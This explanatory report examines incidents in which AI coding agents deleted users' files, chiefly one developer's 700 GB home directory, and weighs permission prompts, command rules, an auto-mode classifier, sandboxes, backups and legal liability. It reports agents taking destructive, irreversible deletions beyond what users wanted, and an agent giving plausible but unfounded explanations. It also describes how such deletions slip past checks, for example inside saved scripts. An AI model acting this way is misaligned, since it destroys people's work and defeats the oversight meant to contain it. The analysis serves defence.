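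The agent may also see no reason to ask for permission if it thinks the user's files are its own leftovers, so an instruction to confirm before deleting the user's files has little effect. Opus 5 might have hesitated over a request to delete a user profile, but it thought it was undoing its own error. An agent in Cursor showed the same confidence in July 2026. According to the forum post *Cursor Agent Completely Wiped My C*, it suspected that it had not fully cleared a build folder, which holds files that a program can regenerate. It then ran a series of deletions that wiped the user's own scripts and a library it was about to use.

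These reports often involve Windows, though the best-known ones don't. Agents on Windows may have to switch between two styles of path and two or three shells with different rules, and the Opus 5 and Cursor cases suggest that this confuses them. This probably doesn't explain Guillemot's case, because his thread mentions /tmp and rm -rf, which suggests a Unix-like system.

### Why the reports don't give a rate

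The reports show that this kind of failure has happened with both Claude and GPT models, and in harnesses from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cursor. It isn't limited to weak models, since Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the strongest available when they deleted their users' files.

These cases can't show how often agents delete users' files. Nobody outside the companies knows how many sessions end without harm, and users have no reason to post about a clean-up that worked. The cases that become famous also have unusual victims or numbers. Shumer had a large following, Davidov's agent deleted pictures of his children, and the report of the junction case included a per-second figure. The developer Joey Kudish also reported that Sol had deleted files it shouldn't have, but he had backups. The Ukrainian report *Нова флагманська модель OpenAI самостійно видаляє файли* (Сизов, 2026) quotes him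 only briefly, after Shumer and Lemos. It also points out that a few users' claims are not statistical proof that the model alone was at fault.

Comparisons between companies are just as unreliable. Claude appears in more of the cases above than any other model, including two cases that involved other companies' tools. This could mean that it deletes more files, that more people use it for programming, or that its users are more active on Reddit.

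Some reports also blame the wrong program. One developer reported that Claude Code kept discarding unsaved changes to a project, but later found that one of the developer's own tools, left running in the background, was discarding them. An agent's confession is not a reliable check on such errors, because Claude may give a plausible explanation when asked about an empty folder, whether or not it has evidence. The December 2025 explanation is more trustworthy because it quotes a specific command from a log.

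Public incident databases do not solve the counting problem, because they depend heavily on the press and a count of their entries would mostly reflect which accidents became news. The AI Incident Database's entry on the Sol deletions collects news articles and blog posts. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) combines several developers' losses into one incident, and its summary and classification are AI-generated. It lists the system's task as "content generation", which is a poor description of an agent that deletes files.

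Zhong, Liao and colleagues took a more systematic approach, analysing 290 public reports of agents misusing files. A collection of that size is useful for finding out which errors recur. But like a shorter list, it leaves out sessions in which nothing went wrong, so it can't show whether the problem is common or very rare.

The companies could give better estimates of how often agents delete users' files, since they can see far more sessions than they publish. OpenAI has described the frequency of deletions by GPT-5.6 only as "a handful" and "extremely rarely", vague phrases that The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* repeats. Anthropic's figure for destructive sessions covers much more than lost home directories.

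OpenAI's simulations before the release provide the closest thing to a rate for Sol. Vaughan cites a rate of 0.019% for severe unwanted actions, compared with 0.003% for GPT-5.5. He applies it to each action an agent takes and concludes that a heavy user should expect a destructive event within a working week. His arithmetic is right if the rate applies to each action, since 1,000 actions a day would then produce about one event every five days.

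The assumption is doubtful, however, because ten thousand users working at that pace would experience about 1,900 such events a day, and only a handful of deletions have been reported. Many of the events may not have been deletions, since OpenAI's category is broader. Others may have done little damage or gone unnoticed. The percentage may also refer to whole conversations rather than single actions. Any of these would make Vaughan's figure too high as an estimate of lost files.

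No similarly prominent case is known from October to early December 2026. OpenAI's fixes and more careful users may have reduced the number of accidents. Journalists may also have stopped reporting new cases because readers had by then seen half a dozen stories about an agent that wiped someone's disk.

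## Which restrictions would have stopped the command

A user can judge each of a coding agent's commands before it runs, either in person or with software. The user can also limit which files the agent's programs can change, whatever the command. A lecture from UT Austin sums up these two approaches as questions: "When must it ask?" and "What can it touch?" A harmless-looking command can start a script that deletes files. Someone judging the command may miss this, while a limit on the files applies to the script too.

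Claude Code offered both kinds of protection in August 2026, but Guillemot has not said which he used. Whether they would have stopped the deletion also depends on how Opus 4.8 ran it, because several protections work reliably only when the rm command is sent straight to the shell. Opus 4.8 may have done this, as Guillemot's first post suggests. Or it may have saved the test in a file and then run the file, which fits the press account of a reused variable.

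### Approval prompts

Claude Code has six permission modes, which determine what Claude can do without asking. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most file edits and shell commands. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews the actions instead. The --dangerously-skip-permissions option turns on bypassPermissions mode, which removes nearly all prompts. Anthropic's manual recommends this mode only for isolated environments. Of the other three modes, one allows routine file changes inside the project, one restricts Claude to planning, and one blocks anything the user hasn't approved in advance.

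Manual mode had long been the default. On 14 August, twelve days before Guillemot's thread, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team subscriptions, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Enterprise customers and API users stayed on manual mode by default for the time being, and people who had chosen their own default kept it. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypassPermissions mode. Guillemot could have been using any of these three modes, though someone who runs many agents at once has a good reason to avoid prompts.

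In Manual mode, Claude Code would probably have asked Guillemot for permission before writing a script to a file and again before running it. The second prompt might have shown little more than the file's name, but he could have read the code at the first. He had already read Fable's script closely enough to object to it, but he would still have had to notice that a variable in the last line no longer held the path of the temporary folder.

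Anthropic's earlier engineering posts reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. So Anthropic also ran an experiment. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

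The testers weren't risking their own files, so a developer at home might be more careful. Anthropic also published the study to justify its new default. But the testers could see the dangerous command, which made their job easier than Guillemot's would have been with a script.

People do consider some questions carefully. They reject 39% of Claude's plans for whole tasks, compared with 3% of single commands. A plan that mentioned testing a deletion script on the home directory might have alarmed Guillemot more than a prompt to run a file.

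### Rules against named commands

Users can also forbid commands in advance. For example, the rule `Bash(rm *)` blocks every shell command that matches the pattern. Anthropic points out that Claude Code enforces such rules itself, whereas an instruction in the prompt only influences what the model tries to do. These rules apply in every permission mode, including bypassPermissions. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, developers on a team can share them.

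This rule would have blocked an rm command that Opus 4.8 sent directly. It would not have blocked a saved script, because Claude Code would have compared the pattern only with the command that started the script. Forbidding rm altogether is also impractical for someone building a clean-up tool. Add-on checks like those in cc-safe-setup can apply more precise rules, but a check that reads only the command would also miss an rm inside a saved script.

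Claude Code has a more useful built-in check for `rm` and `rmdir` commands aimed at critical paths, which include the root folder, the home directory and the working directory (the folder Claude is working in). No user rule can approve such a command in advance. Release notes quoted by the news digest Matins (2026) show that the check already covered the home directory in April, and that as of around 1 May catastrophic removals still caused a prompt under `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. *Compare Versions*, a page that collects Claude Code's release notes, lists a later fix for a case where the check missed `rm -rf $HOME`.

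An up-to-date copy of Claude Code should therefore not have run a plain `rm -rf` on Guillemot's home directory without some further check. Anthropic was releasing updates quickly, and version 2.1.246 came out on 25 August, the day before his thread, according to Ishikawa (2026), in *Claude Code v2.1.246 Major Updates*. There are several ways the deletion could still have happened:

- Guillemot approved a prompt about it.
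- He was in auto mode, where the reviewing model may have made the decision at that time, and it approved the command.
- The check did not recognise the deletion, most likely because it was inside a script.
- He was using an old version or a different harness.

The third fits the press account best. Anthropic's manual warns that the check can miss commands and doesn't replace a control in the operating system. It says the check inspects nested commands and scripts typed on the command line, but doesn't mention scripts saved in files.

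Checks on the text of commands also need constant repair, because the same deletion can be written in many ways. In its release notes for the first week of August, Anthropic (2026) reported closing a gap that had let part of a command bypass the permission checks.

### Automatic checks of each action

The second model in auto mode, which Anthropic also calls a classifier, receives the user's messages and Claude's actions, but not Claude's explanations or the results of earlier commands, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic removes the explanations so that Claude can't persuade the classifier that a dangerous action is safe. It removes the results because a web page or file could contain text written to mislead the classifier.

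The review has two stages. A fast filter first decides whether to block the action, erring on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, the classifier examines the same material again, reasoning step by step about what the action would do and whether the user authorised it. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

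The auto mode classifier looks for actions the user wouldn't want and doesn't switch models, unlike the misuse classifiers that moved Guillemot's session to Opus 4.8. One kind can easily flag an action that the other allows. Auto mode's rules, as of November, allow Claude to review security-related code as part of a task, which is probably what triggered the misuse classifiers. They forbid irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, which the misuse classifiers aren't meant to detect.

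Auto mode could have caught a deletion inside a saved script, because its classifier is supposed to check the contents of any script that Claude writes and then runs. A deletion test that names the home directory should look alarming. But the test was also written so that the guard was supposed to refuse the deletion, so the classifier could have accepted it for the same reason Opus 4.8 did, unless the classifier traced the variable to the last line.

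Another rule in auto mode blocks `rm -rf` on a variable if the classifier can't tell from the conversation what the variable contains. Collab365's *Claude Code blocks agents from wrecking session files and running blind deletes* reported this rule in July. The rule would not have applied if the script set the variable to HOME, as the press account implies.

Miss rates in the four tests below range from 7% to 81%. The lowest comes from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that Anthropic hired to attack the classifier. The highest comes from a stress test summarised in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

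| Test | What the classifier reviewed | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Artificial attacks, after Anthropic had improved the classifier | 7% |
| Study with paid testers | 1,053 prompts with a clearly dangerous command | 11% |
| Anthropic's own sessions | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% |
| Stress test | 128 ambiguous scenarios in running servers and software | 81% |

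The third test is the closest to Guillemot's case, because the agents were trying to help and went too far. The classifier missed about nine of the 52 actions, or 17%, but the sample is so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Guillemot had asked for a tool that deletes files, and a classifier could have mistaken that request for agreement to the command.

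The 81% comes from deliberately ambiguous cases, and many of the risky changes were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without review. The figure is a reason to be wary of relying on auto mode to administer servers, but it gives little evidence about how auto mode would handle a command that deletes a home directory.

The classifier does well compared with people. In the study with paid testers, it missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those, so asking a person as well would have added little. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker, because people may choose different modes for different kinds of work.

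A stricter classifier would catch more but interrupt more often. The fast filter alone missed 6.6% of the 52 actions but blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. With both stages, Anthropic measured false alarms on 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic considers auto mode a clear improvement for people who would otherwise skip all checks, but possibly worse for those who carefully review every action.

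### The operating-system sandbox

While a command runs in Claude Code's sandbox, the operating system stops it from changing files outside a list of allowed folders. The same limits apply to every program the command starts. By default, according to Anthropic's sandbox guide, the allowed folders are the working directory, a temporary folder for the current user and any folders the user has added. Sandboxed commands can still read most other files.

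Anthropic introduced the sandbox in October 2025, and *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) mentions unwanted file deletion as one of the risks. The sandbox uses Seatbelt, which is part of macOS, or a program called bubblewrap on Linux. It is off by default, and users turn it on with /sandbox.

If the sandbox had been on and Claude had been working in an ordinary project folder, Guillemot would have kept nearly all his files. The faulty test could still have tried to delete the home directory, but the operating system would have blocked deletions outside the allowed folders. The resulting errors would probably have revealed the bug. The operating system would have blocked those deletions even if the rm command was in a script and nobody had noticed the reused variable.

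Sandboxed commands can delete the working directory, so the sandbox would have offered little protection if Guillemot had started Claude Code in his home directory, which is quite possible for a task that didn't belong to any one project. Claude can also ask to repeat a failed command outside the sandbox, unless the user has turned this off. In Manual mode the user decides whether to allow it, in auto mode the classifier decides, and in bypassPermissions mode the command runs without approval. If a program the sandbox requires is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox.

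A sandboxed session in the home directory could explain what survived. The script could have deleted most of the home directory, but not the rest of /tmp or most of Claude Code's own folder, where the session logs normally are. Guillemot reported that exactly these two things were left. However, he never mentioned using the sandbox, and it would also have protected several shell settings files.

His task would have been awkward in a sandbox, because the tool had to manage a folder shared by many agents. He could have added /tmp to the allowed folders without exposing the home directory. But on Linux the sandbox normally hides other programs' processes, which would have been a harder problem. Fable's script looked for running agents, so inside the sandbox it would probably have found none and treated all their files as abandoned. With /tmp writable, even a bug-free test could have deleted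 files that other agents still needed. Testing in the sandbox would have required dummy files, and Guillemot would have had to run the finished script outside it.

Docker doesn't work inside the sandbox, most database programs can't connect to their servers from it, and it isn't available on native Windows. The sandbox also covers only shell commands, while Claude's tools for reading and editing files run outside it and follow the permission rules. The University of Vermont warns in its guide that a restriction on shell commands doesn't automatically apply to the file tools, or vice versa.

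In return, the sandbox interrupts the user less often. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, because Claude Code can approve a command automatically when the operating system limits the damage. This figure measures convenience, and the post doesn't estimate how many deletions the sandbox prevented. Fewer prompts may still improve safety indirectly, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment became less careful as prompts accumulated.

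### Containers, virtual machines and separate accounts

A container or virtual machine can enclose all of Claude Code, including its file tools. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* already described both options in June 2026. A University of Cambridge guide explains that a virtual machine is harder to escape from because it has its own operating system core, while a container shares the host's. For an accidental deletion, this difference matters less than which folders the user makes available inside.

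If Guillemot had shared only one project with the container, he could have lost at most that project and whatever else was inside the container. If he had shared his whole home directory with write access, the container would not have protected it. Claude Cowork lets a user allow the agent to read and change files in a folder but not delete them. An `rm -rf` there would fail, though the agent could still ruin a file by overwriting it.

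A separate container for each agent might also have solved Guillemot's original problem, much as a private temporary folder would, but he would have had to recreate part of his development environment in each one. Containers and virtual machines can also fail. Anthropic originally ran the whole Cowork agent inside a virtual machine, but any start-up problem made the product unusable, so it moved the agent outside and kept only code execution inside.

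A separate user account is a simpler option. On a typical Unix-like system, an ordinary user can't delete files in another user's home directory, and can normally delete only their own files in /tmp. If all of Guillemot's agents had run under one extra account, their clean-up script could have deleted their leftovers from /tmp but not his files. HOME would have pointed to the agents' own home directory, so the faulty test would have deleted that instead. The account would have needed its own logins and copies of his projects, and any uncommitted work in those copies would have been at risk.

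| Protection | What it checks or limits | When it acts | On by default in August 2026 | Would it have prevented the deletion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | The command or file edit, as the user sees it | Before the action | On some plans; for new Pro, Max and Team sessions only until 14 August | Only if Guillemot had noticed the bug |
| Rule against rm | The text of the command | Before the command | No | Yes for a direct rm command, no for a saved script |
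| Critical-path check | The targets of rm and rmdir commands | Before the command | Yes | It should have flagged a direct command, but probably not a saved script |
| Auto mode classifier | The user's messages and Claude's actions, including scripts it writes | Before the action | For new Pro, Max and Team sessions from 14 August | Possibly, even in a saved script |
| Built-in sandbox | The files shell commands can change | While the command runs | No | Yes, unless Claude was working in the home directory or ran the command outside the sandbox |
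| Container or virtual machine | The files everything inside can reach | While the session runs | No | Yes, unless Guillemot had shared his home directory with it |
| Separate user account | The files that account can change | While the session runs | No | Yes, for his own home directory |

### Changes to the defaults since August

Anthropic has extended auto mode rather than turning on the sandbox for everyone. From version 2.1.283, auto mode is the default for interactive sessions on every plan. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps for Pro, Max and Team subscribers.

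Since version 2.1.281, in auto and bypassPermissions modes, Claude Code refuses the command if nobody answers the critical-path check's prompt within two minutes. After three unanswered prompts, it refuses, without asking, any further deletions that would trigger the check. But since version 2.1.311, users in bypassPermissions mode can turn the prompt off by setting the variable CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS. Anthropic advises them to do so only in an isolated environment whose contents they don't mind losing.

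By November, auto mode also blocked Claude from deleting files in /tmp by age or name pattern, so Claude had to name the particular files or folders. The manual doesn't give the date when Anthropic added this rule. The rule protects other programs' temporary files, but it would hinder anyone who asked Claude for the kind of clean-up Guillemot wanted.

The sandbox was still off by default in October. Anthropic's engineers describe sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because each new tool may need its own settings. Turning the sandbox on for everyone would break Docker and database connections for many developers, and some of them would probably turn it off.

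## How the files were recovered and who bears the loss

Guillemot got many of his files back. He wrote in his eighth post that a lot of them were on GitHub and that others still existed in "git, nix, file system, session logs, /tmp/, worktrees, etc." He said OpenAI's Codex pieced the fragments together "beautifully". Accounts based only on his first post omit the recovery. The 700 GB in the headlines is the amount deleted, probably far more than he lost for good.

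Guillemot did not say what share of the files Codex recovered or which ones stayed lost. He gave up only on recovering the development environment, which he planned to rebuild. 24 Канал also describes the recovery as partial. Some of the week of work that Tom's Hardware reported lost may have been recovered too, since an agent's logs cover recent work best.

### Where the other copies were

To recover the projects he had pushed to GitHub, Guillemot only had to download them again, because GitHub keeps copies on its own servers. GitHub didn't have any changes he hadn't committed (saved in a project's Git history) and pushed.

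A worktree is an extra working folder for the same Git repository. Developers use worktrees to let several agents work on different branches at once. A worktree outside the home directory would have kept its current files but not the project's history, because the history is stored in the main .git folder and the worktree has only a pointer to it.

Nix is a package manager that stores software in /nix/store, outside the home directory, where an ordinary user normally can't change anything. Nix often copies a project's source code there too when building it. Old copies stay until someone runs Nix's clean-up command, so the store may have held earlier versions of Guillemot's code.

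The leftovers in /tmp also helped. If an earlier clean-up had worked as Guillemot wanted, Codex would have had less to search.

Session logs can be the best source for recent code, because they record the text an agent reads and writes. A program can rebuild a file by starting from a complete copy and repeating the later edits in order. Willison (2026) recovered a lost feature this way in February, after a crash wiped a prototype from /tmp. The tool claude-file-recovery automates the process. According to *Show HN*, its developer, rikk3rt, built it after Claude Code followed a symbolic link and deleted research notes when the backup hadn't run for a month.

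However, logs contain only what passed through the agent, so they don't help recover photographs it never opened or changes the user made in another program. A commenter on rikk3rt's post pointed out that Claude Code deletes its logs after 30 days by default. Deleting the home directory normally deletes the logs too.

### What happens to a deleted file

A file system stores a file's name separately from its contents. The name is an entry in a folder that points to a record of which blocks (small sections of the disk) hold the data. When rm deletes an ordinary file, the file system removes the entry and marks the blocks as free. It doesn't erase them, because that would take much longer, so the old contents stay on the disk until new data overwrites them.

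A recovery program reads the free blocks directly. Some file systems leave enough of the old record for the program to restore whole files with their names. Others, including ext4, which many Linux systems use, clear the list of each file's blocks, so the program often has to recognise files by their contents. Photographs are fairly easy to recognise because they begin with a characteristic sequence of bytes. Source code has no such marker, so a search can return thousands of unnamed pieces of text from different versions of the same files.

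Sorting these pieces is tedious for a person but suits a coding agent. The agent can work out where a fragment belongs by comparing it with an older copy on GitHub or a passage in a session log. Guillemot didn't describe Codex's method, but it probably did roughly this.

Anything the computer writes after the deletion can overwrite the deleted data. Computers write constantly, even when idle, for example to system logs and browser caches. But deleting 700 GB frees so much space that background writes would take a long time to overwrite most of it.

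The TRIM command is the bigger danger on solid-state drives. Flash memory has to be erased before it can be rewritten, so the operating system uses TRIM to identify blocks that no longer hold files, and the drive erases them later. Many drives return only zeros for a trimmed block even before erasing it, so ordinary recovery software can't read the old data. Windows and macOS normally send the command soon after a deletion. Many Linux distributions send it once a week, which can leave anywhere from a few minutes to seven days to recover a file. Guillemot didn't mention what kind of drive he had. If the drive had already trimmed the blocks, Codex's fragments must have come from files that survived elsewhere.

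Other users have recovered less. In the OpenAI forum post *GPT Sol5.6 deleted 1.5 TB of documents and part of OS*, a user describes working remotely on a home computer and learning just before a flight that a folder was empty. The user assumed this was a bug, but got home five hours later to find tax documents and old photographs gone. After a night of recovery work, the user found that 95% of the deleted documents had apparently been overwritten. TRIM may have been the cause instead, since the result looks much the same to a user.

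### What to do first

The order of the first steps matters, because some of the remaining copies may disappear when the computer restarts.

1. Stop the deletion, then the agent and any other program that is writing to the disk.
2. Stop scheduled TRIM. On most Linux systems with systemd, the command is `sudo systemctl stop fstrim.timer`.
3. Copy the session logs and /tmp to another drive. A restart may empty /tmp. It also closes deleted files that a running program still has open, which on Linux the user can often copy out through the /proc folder.
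4. Shut the computer down, start it from another drive, make a complete copy of the affected disk and search the copy.

Installing a recovery program on the affected disk is a common mistake, because it may overwrite the deleted files. Running an agent there carries the same risk, because the harness logs what the agent reads and writes that log to the disk. It is unclear whether Guillemot ran Codex on the original disk or on a copy.

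### Backups an agent can delete

A backup protects files from an agent only if the agent can't change the backup. The accidental command in Guillemot's case would have left many backups intact, but the same agent could have destroyed them with a different command.

| Copy | Would `rm -rf` on the home directory delete it? | Could an agent with the user's permissions destroy it another way? |
|---|---|---|
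| Local Git branches | Yes, if the project is in the home directory | Yes |
| Folder synchronised with a cloud service | Yes, and the service repeats the deletion, though many services keep deleted files for a limited time | Yes |
| Connected backup drive | Only if it appears as a folder inside the home directory | Yes, if the user can write to it |
| GitHub repository | No | Yes, with the user's saved login, unless rules block it |
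| Read-only system snapshot | No | Only with administrator rights |
| Versioned backup under a separate login | No | No, if the agent can't get that login |
| Disconnected drive | No | No |

A second branch in the same repository is a weak backup. *How I recovered code that Claude lost* describes a session in which Claude Code rewrote a repository's history and then found 7 commits where it expected about 32. The backup branch didn't help because the tool had rewritten every branch, including that one. The developer recovered the code from Claude Code's logs.

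GitHub lets a repository's owner protect a branch so that nobody can delete it or replace its history. An agent can still add bad commits, but the earlier versions remain. However, an agent that can use a login with administrator rights can remove the protection or delete the whole repository.

A snapshot records the state of a file system at one moment. An ordinary user's rm can't change a read-only snapshot, so Guillemot would have been able to restore his home directory quickly from one. But snapshots are often on the same disk as the original files, and the account that controls them can delete them. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* reports that a developer named Grigorev lost a database with two and a half years of records, along with the snapshots he had counted on as backups. Claude Code had been running Terraform,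 a tool that creates and removes cloud servers and databases. Amazon's support staff helped restore the data within about a day. Grigorev then added protections against deletion and planned to test regularly whether he could restore the database.

The safest common arrangement is a second machine that fetches the files itself and keeps old versions. The developer's computer then needs no login for the backup, so an agent working there has none to misuse. The old versions are essential because a backup that only mirrors the home directory every night would also mirror its deletion. The user also needs a copy of the backup's password or key outside the home directory, or it would be deleted with the files.

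### Why Claude Code's undo function would not have helped

Claude Code has an undo function called checkpointing. Before each user prompt, it saves the state of the files Claude edits, and the command /rewind restores them. According to Anthropic's manual as of September, checkpointing tracks only changes that Claude makes with its file-editing tools, so /rewind can't restore a file deleted by a shell command such as rm.

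Rewinding also usually doesn't restore edits by subagents, and it skips symbolic links. By default, Claude Code deletes a session's saved copies after about 30 days. Anthropic describes the feature as quick recovery within a session and recommends Git for permanent history. Claude Code keeps the saved copies in the same hidden folder as the session logs, so if they survived, Codex might still have recovered earlier versions of a few files from them.

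### What Anthropic's terms allow a user to claim

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make users responsible for all of Claude's actions on their behalf and require them to accept that these may not "operate as you intended". Anthropic provides the service "as is", at the user's risk, and excludes liability for damages as far as the law permits. If Anthropic is still liable, its liability is limited to $100 or what the user paid in the previous six months, whichever is greater. A subscriber who paid $200 a month could therefore claim at most $1,200 for lost files.

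Anthropic says these terms cover Claude Code on the Free, Pro and Max plans. Its *Commercial Terms of Service* cover it on the Team and Enterprise plans and through the API. They raise the limit to 12 months of fees but specifically exclude damages for lost data. Guillemot hasn't said which plan he used, and his thread mentions no claim for compensation.

European consumers have somewhat stronger rights. In the British version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), the company accepts liability for foreseeable losses caused by its negligence or breach of contract, up to six months of fees or £100. The version for the European Economic Area and Switzerland uses €100 instead of £100, and Anthropic states in it that users keep their statutory rights. But in both versions, users agree not to use the service for commercial purposes, and Anthropic accepts no liability for lost business.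 These terms could be a problem for a developer who uses a personal subscription at work.

Whether such limits are enforceable depends on national law. In the forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, one user reports filing a claim against OpenAI under Australian consumer law for lost income, lost intellectual property and repair costs. The outcome isn't public. The deletion had destroyed the local logs, so the user also asked OpenAI to preserve its server logs, which someone in that position may need to prove what the company's agent did.

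### The new European rules on defective software

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products without proof of negligence. It covers software, even when customers use it over the internet, and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. Companies can't exclude or cap this liability in their contracts.

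The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, so it doesn't cover Guillemot's loss in August. The date was 9 December until the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed it in May. Products already on the market remain under the old directive of 1985, which doesn't mention data. Courts may have trouble telling old products from new ones when software changes every few days. An update counts as a new product only if it substantially modifies the existing one.

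The new rules would probably not have helped him anyway. The text published by the Council of the European Union (2024) gives files deleted from a hard drive as an example of damage that deserves compensation, including the cost of restoring them. But to avoid too many lawsuits, it excludes data used for professional purposes, even if the owner also uses them privately. Physical property, by contrast, is excluded only if it is used exclusively for professional purposes. Family photographs like those Claude Cowork deleted would qualify, but most of the source code on a developer's machine would not.

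For private files, the main dispute would be whether the agent was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect. A warning doesn't make a defective product safe, so a company couldn't rely only on the word "dangerously" in a setting's name. Courts must also consider foreseeable misuse, including lapses of concentration. A manufacturer can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although a country may restrict that defence.

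A user who can restore everything from a backup at no cost may have no material loss to claim. If there is no backup, the company could argue that the user was negligent, which can reduce or remove its liability. The directive's example of such negligence is a failure to install updates, and it is unclear whether a missing backup also counts.

### Backups or safer defaults

The case against the user is that he should have kept backups, which also protect against theft, broken disks and typing errors. An external drive costs little compared with a week of a developer's time. 24 Канал took this view, reporting that Guillemot had relied on modern tools instead of making daily backups. His thread doesn't mention backups. Others think users give agents too much access. In the discussion that tamnd started about the December 2025 deletion, ashishb described running agents in a container that includes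 only the current folder. Grigorev blamed himself, writing that he had "over-relied" on the agent.

A missing backup can make a deletion permanent, but it doesn't cause it. In the statement Willison quoted, OpenAI attributed GPT-5.6's deletions to both the users' settings and a mistake by the model. Users could have changed their settings, but only OpenAI could retrain the model or change what Codex allowed by default.

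Anthropic's position has another weakness. Under its terms, users shouldn't rely on Claude's actions "without independently confirming their accuracy", but checking a deletion after it has happened is little use. Anthropic also sells Claude Code as an agent that can work unattended, and in August it made a second model the default reviewer on several plans because people approve nearly everything.

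Anthropic therefore deserves most of the blame for the deletion, unless Guillemot had turned off protections that would have stopped it. He was largely responsible for how much stayed lost, because as an experienced developer he knew how to keep a backup. That argument is much weaker for people who use Cowork to tidy a desktop, many of whom have never heard of a snapshot.

Claude Code could also make some of these backups itself, by requesting a file system snapshot before running any script that deletes files. macOS and some Linux file systems can take one in seconds, because a snapshot copies no data at first. Deleted files would keep taking up space until the snapshot expired, which would have been a drawback for Guillemot, who was trying to free up his disk.
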